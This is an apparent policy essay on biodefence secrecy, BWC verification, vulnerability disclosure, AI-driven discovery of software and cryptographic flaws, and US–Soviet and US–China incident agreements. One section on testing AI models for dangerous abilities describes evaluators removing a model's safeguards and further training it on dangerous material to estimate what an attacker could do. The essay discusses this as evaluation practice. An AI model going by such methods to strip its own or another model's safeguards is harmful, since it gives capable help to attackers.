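A few weeks after the Times article, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to journalists and two senators, and five people died. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's institute at Fort Detrick, had sent the letters alone. He had died by suicide that summer, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. Investigators traced the anthrax to a flask in his care, but more than a hundred people had access to material from it.

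A National Research Council committee reviewed the science in 2011 and found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the anthrax having come from the flask, but that the science alone could not establish its source. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the powder in the laboratory without anyone noticing. The FBI replied that its case also rested on other evidence, such as Ivins's unexplained late nights at work.

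There is more doubt that Ivins sent the letters than that the anthrax came from a US biodefence laboratory. The committee agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain, which American defence laboratories used widely. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also considers a US biodefence laboratory the apparent source. If that is right, the anthrax used in the deadliest biological attack in American history came from research meant to protect against such attacks.

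The attack also made the programme much larger. Civilian biodefence spending rose from $414 million in 2001 to a requested $7.6 billion for 2005 and drew in thousands of academic scientists. If each person with access to dangerous material has a one in 100,000 chance per year of misusing it, the chance of at least one misuse in 20 years is about 4 percent with 200 people and about 63 percent with 5,000. Background checks can lower the individual risk, but they would have to lower it 25-fold to offset that growth.

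### Why the United States rejected inspections

From 1995 to 2001, negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations to the Biological Weapons Convention. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the United States could not support the draft even with changes. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives his reasons.

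Chemical weapons inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of recognisable factories. But Mahley said that thousands or tens of thousands of American sites did biological work that could be relevant to the convention, and the list kept changing. Countries would declare an almost random selection of sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those. If declarations covered one relevant site in ten, and inspectors visited one in ten of the declared sites each year, a randomly placed weapons laboratory would have a 1 percent chance of a visit each year, and a government that was cheating would not declare its laboratory at all.

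Mahley also worried about what honest countries would reveal. The United States had the most extensive biodefence programme of any participant, and most of it was then military. Declaring all of it would expose secrets, while leaving parts out would give other countries a place to hide weapons work. Drug and biotechnology companies had commercial reasons to object. A plant's capacity shows how large a market the company expects, and its layout can show how the company keeps costs down. A false accusation could hurt a company even if inspectors later cleared it.

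Tucker reports that the administration feared visits might compromise its secret threat studies, which fits Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. But the Times revealed three of those studies six weeks after Mahley spoke, so the secrets probably included the bomblet tests, which some US officials had considered offensive work.

Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) replied in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* that several American objections had no basis in the draft. They regarded the protocol as one part of a "web of deterrence" that also included export controls and medical defences, so it did not have to catch every violator to be useful. Leonard similarly told Congress that an imperfect protocol would still improve American security (Mahley, 2001, *The Biological Weapons Convention*). Mahley's point about random visits was correct, but the draft also provided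 for investigations of suspicious outbreaks. Such an investigation at Sverdlovsk could have settled in months questions that took more than a decade to resolve.

Russia and China wanted that provision removed. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks would have failed whatever the United States did. Russia wanted to set quantities of pathogens that any country could hold without suspicion. Iran and others wanted to abolish the export controls that limited their access to biological equipment. American officials were themselves divided between those who wanted something like the chemical weapons inspections and those who wanted much less. Ward had been deputy head of the American delegation and had reason to spread the blame, but his account of the Russian and Iranian demands is specific. Pearson and colleagues reply that more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries taking part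 had just backed the chairman's draft as the basis for a final decision. The talks required consensus, though, so a few determined opponents could have blocked the draft if the United States had not withdrawn first.

### Treaty talks and risky research since 2025

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged other countries to use the opening, which came after more than two decades of American opposition to verification.

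The United States followed up with little detail and submitted no working paper. American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. Its flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the topics. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, the senior American speaker, Thomas DiNanno, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He also said that AI might eventually support verification, but did not explain how.

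AI could weaken one of Mahley's objections, because software can compare records from tens of thousands of sites and inspectors cannot. But if one of 20,000 sites were a violator and the software wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others, it would produce about 200 false alarms and at most one real one. Someone would have to visit the flagged sites to find out whether any alarm was real. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that AI cannot create a verification system that the convention's members have not agreed to.

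Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are still negotiating over whether to hold talks on verifying compliance. By the end of an August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5 percent of a report on strengthening the convention, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The nearly finished section on verification sets out what future talks might cover and would not authorise any inspections. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States questioned the words "legally binding", and that Russia and Iran had objected to parts of the report in recent sessions. No part of the report is final until every country accepts all of it. The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027.

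Washington has meanwhile restricted some of the research itself. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in ways that could seriously damage society. The definition includes making a vaccine less effective, so a project like Jefferson might now fall under the ban. An independent body must review borderline proposals, and agencies can ask for a review within 30 days if the work is critical to national security. The policy still allows vaccine and drug development against biological weapons. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), some experts said that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak.

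The policy prohibits purely computational research only if it involves a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern. Researchers can therefore generally design a dangerous agent on a computer, but they cannot use federal money to make it.

### Testing AI models for dangerous abilities

Companies that build frontier AI also do research on threats they hope to prevent. Before releasing a model, they and outside testers check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They sometimes remove its safeguards first, because they learn little from a model's refusals about what it could do for someone who got around them.

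Some problems of biodefence recur here. Testers have to guess how an attacker would behave and can guess wrong. Publishing a detailed result may help attackers, while withholding it makes outsiders suspicious. An employee with access to a model that has no safeguards could misuse it, as the FBI believes Ivins misused his flask.

Ordinary testing of a commercial AI model is much easier to defend than Clear Vision, in which the CIA's contractor built a bomblet that the United States would not otherwise have had. The model has the same abilities whether or not anyone measures them, so a company that stopped testing would release the same product and know less about it.

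A defensive purpose does not justify every test of an AI model. Testers can train a model further on dangerous material to see how capable a determined attacker could make it, but this can create a more dangerous model than the developer would otherwise have had. The case for doing so is good when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because attackers could then do the same training themselves. It is weaker when the weights will stay on the developer's own computers, because the further-trained copy may be the most dangerous thing a thief could find there.

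No treaty bans frontier AI, so testing it cannot make other countries doubt US compliance with a treaty the way the secret projects did. Tests that involve biology are an exception. If a defence agency secretly measured how well AI could design pathogens, foreign governments would have much the same reason for suspicion as in 2001. The July policy would not necessarily prevent such work.

Tucker proposed declaring every biodefence project, including the secret ones, and withholding only the technical details that could help an attacker. AI companies can go further by letting outsiders see those details in confidence. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of a February 2026 risk report by the AI developer Anthropic, and called its review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Such reviews need independent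 experts who can tell whether a test was realistic. Homeland Security News Wire also reports that SecureBio and RAND examined transcripts from a 2025 study of beginners doing laboratory work with AI, and found that the models had often given wrong advice. A company that looked only at whether the beginners succeeded could have blamed their failure on the difficulty of laboratory work, and would have had less warning that a more accurate model might change the result.

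## Whether secret cyber capabilities can be restrained

No treaty limits the number of cyber weapons, and inspectors could hardly verify one that did. The most valuable of these weapons depend on a software vulnerability that the vendor does not know about. A country can let inspectors count its missiles without losing them, but if it shows a rival the vulnerability, the rival can fix it and make the weapon useless. This makes Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security most severe for cyber weapons. A count would mean little anyway, since anyone who has the code can copy it in seconds.

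A secret flaw also endangers the country that keeps it. American and Chinese offices use many of the same products, so an agency that stays silent about a flaw to spy on foreigners leaves American hospitals and banks open to whoever finds it next. The danger depends on how soon someone else finds the flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 secret flaws in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) and estimated that outsiders find 5.7 percent of them in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public bug reports in *Taking Stock* (2017) and estimated 15 to 20 percent. The table shows the chance that someone else has found a given flaw if the yearly rate stays constant. The last row is hypothetical.

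| Yearly rate of rediscovery | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 11% | 25% |
| 15% | 28% | 56% |
| 50% | 75% | 97% |

At RAND's rate of rediscovery, an agency can expect most of the flaws it keeps secret to stay unknown to others for years. If AI raised the rate to 50 percent, as it might, others would soon find most of them.

### The Morris worm and the encryption standard

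The Department of Defense helped build the system through which people report flaws and vendors fix them. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. By a common estimate, it slowed or stopped about 6,000 of the 60,000 connected computers. Experts at several universities soon worked out how to stop it but had trouble telling everyone else, partly because many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves. Within weeks DARPA founded the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University.

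The team took reports of flaws, passed them privately to the vendor and warned the public once a fix was ready. Some researchers complained that vendors ignored flaws the public had not heard of, and in 2000 the team began publishing most flaws after 45 days, whether or not they had been fixed. Many other countries founded their own teams. DARPA had little to lose from any of this, because it did not collect foreign intelligence and had no use for unrepaired flaws.

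The NSA did have something to lose. In the mid-1970s it advised on the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that IBM designed for the government's unclassified data and that banks around the world adopted. According to a declassified history by Thomas Johnson, an NSA historian, the agency helped IBM strengthen the cipher's internal tables and pressed the company to shorten the key, the secret number that locks and unlocks a message. The NSA wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and it and IBM settled on 56.

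IBM's researchers had discovered a powerful method of attacking ciphers. The NSA already knew of it and asked them to keep it secret. The cipher's odd tables therefore went unexplained, and many outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. When Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the same method around 1990, they found that the cipher resisted it remarkably well, which showed that the critics had been wrong about the tables for fifteen years.

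They were right about the key. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so losing eight bits cut the time for an exhaustive search by a factor of 256. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. With a 64-bit key, the same search would have taken about 20 months. Both changes made sense for an agency that wanted a cipher strong enough to stop most attackers but not an attacker with the NSA's computers.

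A later case was worse. In 2006 American standards officials approved a random number generator that the NSA had promoted and probably had a secret way to predict. They withdrew it in 2014, after documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden strengthened suspicions of a back door. By then Juniper Networks had built the generator into firewalls that US government agencies used. In 2015 Juniper found that an intruder had altered the firewalls' code, apparently taking over the NSA's suspected back door.

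### How agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw

US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a vendor about a security flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" here means the interests of each agency. The policy dates from 2010, but few outsiders had heard of it until 2014. That year researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, and reporters asked whether the NSA had known about it, which the agency denied. Michael Daniel, President Barack Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, then published some of the questions that officials asked about each flaw and admitted that agencies had not fully carried out the 2010 policy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation sued to obtain the policy, and the Trump administration published a fuller charter in November 2017.

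Under the charter, an agency that finds or buys knowledge of an unreported flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. The other agencies have five working days to object to the submitting agency's recommendation. If they cannot agree, a review board votes, and the losing side can appeal to the National Security Council. Each year the board reviews the flaws it has kept secret. Its members come from the Departments of Defense, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office.

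They weigh four kinds of interest:

1. **Defence:** how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and whether users would install a fix.
2. **Operations:** how useful the flaw is for intelligence, law enforcement or war, and whether another method would do as well.
3. **Commerce:** how companies would react if they learned that the government had known.
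4. **Foreign relations:** how other governments would react.

The board can also choose something in between, such as warning allied governments in secret or keeping the flaw but restricting its use.

In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its own review, counting only products made or used in the United States. That figure doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how long the agency used them before disclosing them. The agency could disclose 91 minor flaws out of 100, keep nine serious ones, and report the same percentage. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, according to a one-page official report that the journalist Kim Zetter described in 2025. Ten of these had come before the government's review board in earlier years, so the government had presumably kept them secret for a time. The report did not say how many flaws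 were still secret.

Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, who had both worked on cybersecurity at the White House, proposed in *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2016) that the Department of Homeland Security run the secretariat instead of the NSA. They also wanted to close a loophole for flaws that the government buys under a confidentiality agreement. That year the FBI had paid an outside group to open a dead terrorist's iPhone without buying the details of the method, so it had nothing to submit. A 2017 Senate bill to write the process into law did not pass. Other critics, such as Dave Aitel, formerly of the NSA, and Matt Tait, formerly of its British counterpart, objected that each disclosure may deprive the US of an intelligence source and help foreign governments recognise past American operations.

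The process is some evidence that institutions can restrain capabilities nobody outside knows about. Officials wrote the 2010 policy without pressure from a public campaign. Among other examples, the Bush administration dropped a 2003 plan to freeze Saddam Hussein's bank accounts by cyberattack because officials feared the damage would spread through the world's banks. But by Daniel's own account, agencies did not take the 2010 policy seriously enough until outsiders found out about it. Each improvement since then has followed a scandal, a lawsuit or a leak, much as Schlosser would expect.

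### The 2017 leak

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the NSA. Nobody has publicly established who they were. Their most damaging release, in April 2017, included a tool for attacking Microsoft Windows that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years. The agency had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft had released a fix in March.

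Many organisations had not installed the patch. On 12 May the WannaCry attack used the flaw to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking files and demanding payment. Hospitals in England cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The United States and Britain blamed the attack on North Korea. In June Russian military intelligence used the same flaw, along with other methods, in an attack on Ukraine called NotPetya. It spread to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion.

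Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles. The leaked American discovery could be used more than once, unlike a missile, and two hostile governments used it within seven weeks.

Five years of updates would have reached far more machines than the two months between the fix's release and WannaCry did. The NSA's defenders are right that disclosure does not protect people who never update their computers, and that the tool produced a great deal of intelligence. But the NSA can also lose such a tool without a theft. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Chinese hackers had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything, and suggested that they had copied them from an American attack.

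### Pledges and norms

Governments can agree on how to use weapons even when they cannot count them. In September 2015 Obama and President Xi Jinping pledged that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking to help its companies, and they agreed to set up a hotline. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. The United States had indicted five Chinese officers in 2014 and threatened sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit to Washington.

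The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. Its data showed the decline starting in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have caused all of it. Xi was reorganising the army and cracking down on corruption at the time, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private gain. Some of the work also moved to China's civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were harder to detect. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge, and the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with a long campaign of theft from technology companies.

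Most likely, American pressure and Xi's own interests reduced the theft for two or three years, and the pledge gave both sides a clear standard to cite. Klyman and Piliero use the pledge as a model for AI, but such a pledge helps only while the threat behind it remains credible.

In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on a broader set of eleven voluntary norms. Under these norms, governments should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime or attack computer emergency response teams like the one DARPA founded, and should encourage people to report security flaws. The General Assembly endorsed the norms on 23 December. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The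 norms have given governments a shared standard for accusing one another, but there is little sign that they have stopped any attack a government badly wanted to make.

### Defend forward

In 2018 the Department of Defense adopted a policy of "defend forward", which means disrupting attackers on foreign networks before they reach American ones. President Trump made it easier to approve such operations without a long debate among agencies. During the congressional elections that November, Cyber Command reportedly cut the internet connection of a Russian company that had spread propaganda in 2016. The command has also sent teams to search friendly countries' networks at their invitation, and has published some of the hostile software the teams found.

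The political scientists Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, who supplied much of the theory, argue that threats do not deter rivals below the level of war, because rivals are in constant contact and gain from many intrusions that are each too minor to punish. They expect continual resistance to teach both sides which actions the other will tolerate, producing a tacit bargain of the kind Schelling described.

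Jason Healey, a former White House cybersecurity official, warned in 2019 that the opposite could happen. Each side may see the other's forward defence as an attack and respond in kind. Cyber weapons can also make a crisis less stable. A vendor may repair the flaw a weapon exploits at any time, so a commander who expects a war has some reason to strike while the weapon still works. An intruder who is only watching a power grid also looks much like one who is preparing to switch it off.

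Experiments give some support to the optimists. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in 2019 that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with the same effects. Healey proposed a fair test of constant engagement: whether hostile activity would fall. It has not visibly fallen. In 2020 FireEye discovered that Russian intelligence had entered several federal departments through a software update, an intrusion that Cyber Command and the NSA had missed. In 2023 and 2024 American agencies reported Chinese hackers inside power, water and transport networks, apparently preparing for sabotage in a war. None of this led to armed conflict, so constant engagement has not proved as dangerous as its critics feared. It is impossible to tell from public information whether attacks would have been worse without it.

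### AI as a finder of flaws

All of these policies assume that serious flaws are scarce and that finding them takes skilled people. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which let companies search their own software with its Mythos model. By late May about 200 organisations had joined, and the model had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. That vulnerability count is more than 250 times the number of flaws the US government disclosed in fiscal year 2023.

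In June Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos had needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". He said this came from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command. Warner was describing an authorised test, though many people online thought he meant a real breach. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) gives a more cautious account from an official, who said that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment, so the stronger claim depends on one senator's memory of a private briefing. Even the weaker claim suggests that a stockpile of flaws will be harder to keep secret.

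The NSA also came to rely on Mythos 5, an Anthropic model it did not own. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the agency lost access after the administration ordered Anthropic that month to keep foreign nationals away from its newest models. More than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that Mythos was good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and many of them already used other models for the same work. If they are right, anyone who keeps a flaw secret faces a rising rate of rediscovery by others.

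Mythos could find weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography as well as in software. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks from July. One was on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the cipher that replaced the Data Encryption Standard. The other was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method intended to withstand quantum computers. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that the HAWK attack cut the estimated work of breaking the smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, equivalent to shortening a key by 26 bits. HAWK's developers withdrew it from the American standards competition the next day. Nobody was depending on HAWK yet, so publishing the attack did no harm and kept a weak design out of use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to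 become good at finding such weaknesses, because the world was just choosing its new cryptographic methods.

### The dispute over cryptography research

The discoveries that followed were more awkward, because they concerned cryptography already in use. On 2 December the NSA told agencies to speed up the move to "post-quantum" methods, which rest on different mathematics, and called the discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat". The NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement, quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

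By then, the NSA had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause such research, except in small teams working closely with the agency. Reuters added on 6 December that Google had also stopped, and that the NSA was considering stricter rules. These included requiring security clearances for people doing sensitive work, limiting what commercial models could do, and giving the agency a first look at significant findings. The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026) notes that Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become requirements.

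In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the middle of 2027, years earlier than previously planned. They did not mention a pause. According to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the statement suggested that testing had continued. This conflicts with the Reuters report unless the small teams were still at work.

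The companies cited Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that testing cryptography makes it stronger. Goldwasser accepts careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research.

If rivals have a 50 percent chance of finding a weakness within a year, they have about a 29 percent chance of finding it during six months in which the method is withheld. Publishing the method at once would guarantee that they had it while most systems still used the old cryptography. Six months of secrecy is therefore worth having, but after three years the chance would be 88 percent. A pause in research, by contrast, does not delay rivals who are working independently, and it leaves defenders less able to guess what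 those rivals have found.

The best argument for a pause is that dangerous work can be stolen. The Shadow Brokers could publish the NSA's tools only because the NSA had made them, and an AI company may be easier to steal from. Replacing cryptography also takes much longer than updating a program, and spies who have stored encrypted messages can read them later whatever anyone does now. These risks support strict security and small teams for the most dangerous work, but they are a poor reason to stop testing new cryptographic methods that the world is about to depend on.

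The NSA has tried to restrain cryptographers. In 1981 an academic committee recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication, and some did, but the arrangement could not bind foreigners. Through most of the 1990s the government made companies weaken the encryption they sold abroad. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make many American websites use that weakened encryption. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) finds that governments find knowledge and software much harder to control than physical things, and advises caution about using encryption policy as a model for AI.

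### Extending the disclosure process to AI companies

The existing process applies only to government agencies, and ten agencies could not debate every flaw that a model finds. AI companies have less reason than the NSA to keep flaws secret, because they do not spy on foreign governments. For ordinary software, they should report flaws to the vendor by default and publish them after a fixed period, as the Carnegie Mellon team does. A committee would then need to consider only the exceptions, such as a flaw that no vendor can repair.

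It is harder to decide who should see the reports first. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in *Sleight of Hand* (2023) that officials pass these reports to organisations that work with China's intelligence services. An American rule that let the NSA see reports first would invite the same suspicion, and foreign customers would have reason to avoid American models. Schwartz and Knake's argument for a civilian secretariat is therefore stronger here than it was in 2016.

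Weaknesses in cryptography need a different body, because there is no single vendor to tell and most of the experts are outside government. Anthropic tried one approach in November with separate findings about lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum methods. It showed drafts to the government and to outside cryptographers, more than 20 of whom formed a group that published an assessment alongside the papers. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, considers the group's statement the important part of the episode. The group found no practical break in current standards. But rumours had spread for several days beforehand, and one mathematician blamed the panic on Anthropic's secrecy.

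Such a group has to be able to check the claims. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green says that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to confirm, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. An attack that only speeds up a very long calculation is much harder to check. A computer can verify the proof, but experts still have to decide whether the theorem means what the company says it does. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the group also asked companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had put into attacking them. The government has never published anything comparable through its own process.

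OpenAI and Anthropic have given no date for publishing the details of the weaknesses they reported in December. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained that he had to make decisions based on "whisper networks" and trust that the companies were not hiding attacks. Outsiders were in the same position with the tables in the Data Encryption Standard, and they waited fifteen years for an explanation. A publication deadline tied to the switch to post-quantum methods, with outside cryptographers reviewing any extension, would let people prepare without having to trust the NSA or the companies.

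## Whether hotlines and incident agreements reduce risk between rivals

Confidence-building measures are agreements that reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting weapons, and they need little verification. A hotline lets leaders ask what is happening before they react, and an incident agreement sets rules for how captains and pilots behave when they meet. Governments give up little by signing these agreements, so a signature is weak evidence of restraint. Whether anyone used them when relations were bad is better evidence.

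### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, a letter from Khrushchev took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy through the American embassy in Moscow. Two days later Khrushchev had his next reply read out on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August. Schelling had been among the first to suggest one.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow used teleprinters, never a telephone, because leaders might speak rashly or misunderstand an interpreter. Each side wrote in its own language. The Department of Defense ran the American end from the military command centre in the Pentagon, where officers and translators exchanged test messages with Moscow around the clock.

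Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. McNamara later recalled that the line ended at the Pentagon and that he had to get the messages relayed to the White House. Johnson and Kosygin exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and Johnson told Kosygin that the American aircraft flying towards it were only going to investigate. Soviet forces could see those aircraft and might have thought the United States was joining the war, so this message is the best evidence that the hotline reduced a real danger.

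Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. During the October 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Brezhnev sent his sharpest warning through the Soviet embassy in Washington rather than the hotline, and the United States raised its forces' alert level. A hotline speeds up messages, but leaders still decide whether to use it and what to say.

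### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and aimed their guns at each other. The destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past an American aircraft carrier and crashed into the sea, killing the bomber's crew.

The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union agreed to them in 1970. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Its main rules were:

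- Ships must keep clear of each other and follow the international rules for avoiding collisions.
- Ships watching another fleet must stay far enough away not to endanger or hinder it.
- Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and must not shine searchlights at their bridges.
- Pilots must not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them.
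- Each side must give three to five days' notice of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft.

The agreement set no minimum distance and did not cover submarines under water.

Officers from the US and Soviet navies met every year to go through the incidents one by one, usually without publicity. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. In 1985, after a Soviet sentry shot an American officer in East Germany, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger restricted the social events planned for that year's meeting. The Soviet navy postponed its visit, but the two sides met later.

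The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones reported in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) that serious incidents had fallen from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in 1982–83. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because if incidents happened independently, a yearly count of around 100 would normally vary by only about 10. The Soviet navy had also grown and was spending more time far from home, so the rate per encounter probably fell further than the total did.

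We can be less sure that the agreement caused the decline. Relations improved in the early 1970s anyway, and the navies decided for themselves which incidents to count as serious. But by 1983 relations were very bad again, and incidents were still well below the level of the 1960s. In October 1973 about 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean. Soviet ships practised attacks on American carriers, yet there was no serious collision.

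The agreement did not help when a government wanted an incident. In February 1988 the USS Yorktown and the USS Caron asserted a right of passage by entering waters near Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed, and two Soviet ships deliberately bumped them. The two governments settled the dispute in 1989 by agreeing on what the law of the sea allowed.

Allen and Chan could count this agreement as a success for defence institutions. The Navy helped negotiate and run it because its own ships and sailors were in danger, and it could follow the rules without giving up much that it valued.

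### The risk reduction centres and the cyber channel

In the early 1980s Warner, by then a senator, and Sam Nunn proposed centres where American and Soviet staff would work together to prevent a nuclear crisis. The Reagan administration accepted a much narrower version. Under an agreement of September 1987, each country opened its own Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, the American one at the State Department and the Soviet one at the defence ministry. The centres exchanged routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests and inspections under the INF Treaty. The United States and Russia later exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START alone.

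In June 2013 Obama and President Vladimir Putin added cyber incidents to the centres' work and set up a telephone line between their senior cybersecurity officials. The United States first used the cyber channel on 31 October 2016, to warn Russia against interfering further in the presidential election. Russia's reply was noncommittal. There was no sign on election day that hackers had changed votes, but nobody outside Moscow knows whether they had planned to. Russian intelligence had stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails before the warning, and it had done so deliberately, so there was no misunderstanding for the channel to clear up.

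The centres' routine work has lasted better. When Russia suspended New START in 2023 and stopped sending most of the notices the treaty required, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Both sides still had reason to avoid mistaking a test for an attack.

### Calls that China did not answer

The United States and China have had similar channels since 1998, when they agreed to hold regular military talks on safety at sea. They added a telephone line between defence ministries in 2008 and rules for encounters between ships and aircraft in 2014. China has repeatedly refused to use these channels when the United States most wanted it to.

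On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 spy plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for eleven days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, but for hours he could not get anyone to take his calls. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and China declined. Its defence ministry said the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

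One explanation is that Chinese officers cannot speak for their government until the Communist Party's leaders have agreed on a position. This fits China's silence in 2001, when Beijing first had to find out what had happened, but not its refusal in 2023, which it explained. Another is that Beijing treats military contact as a favour it can withdraw. It suspended several military dialogues in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed them only after Xi met Biden in November 2023.

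Chinese officials have also objected that making American spy flights near China safer will encourage more of them, as a seat belt may encourage a driver to speed. American and Soviet fleets followed each other around the world, so both gained from safer encounters. But China rarely sends spy planes along the American coast, and it may want American crews to feel some danger. In September 2018, four years after China agreed to the rules for encounters, a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS Decatur in the South China Sea. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

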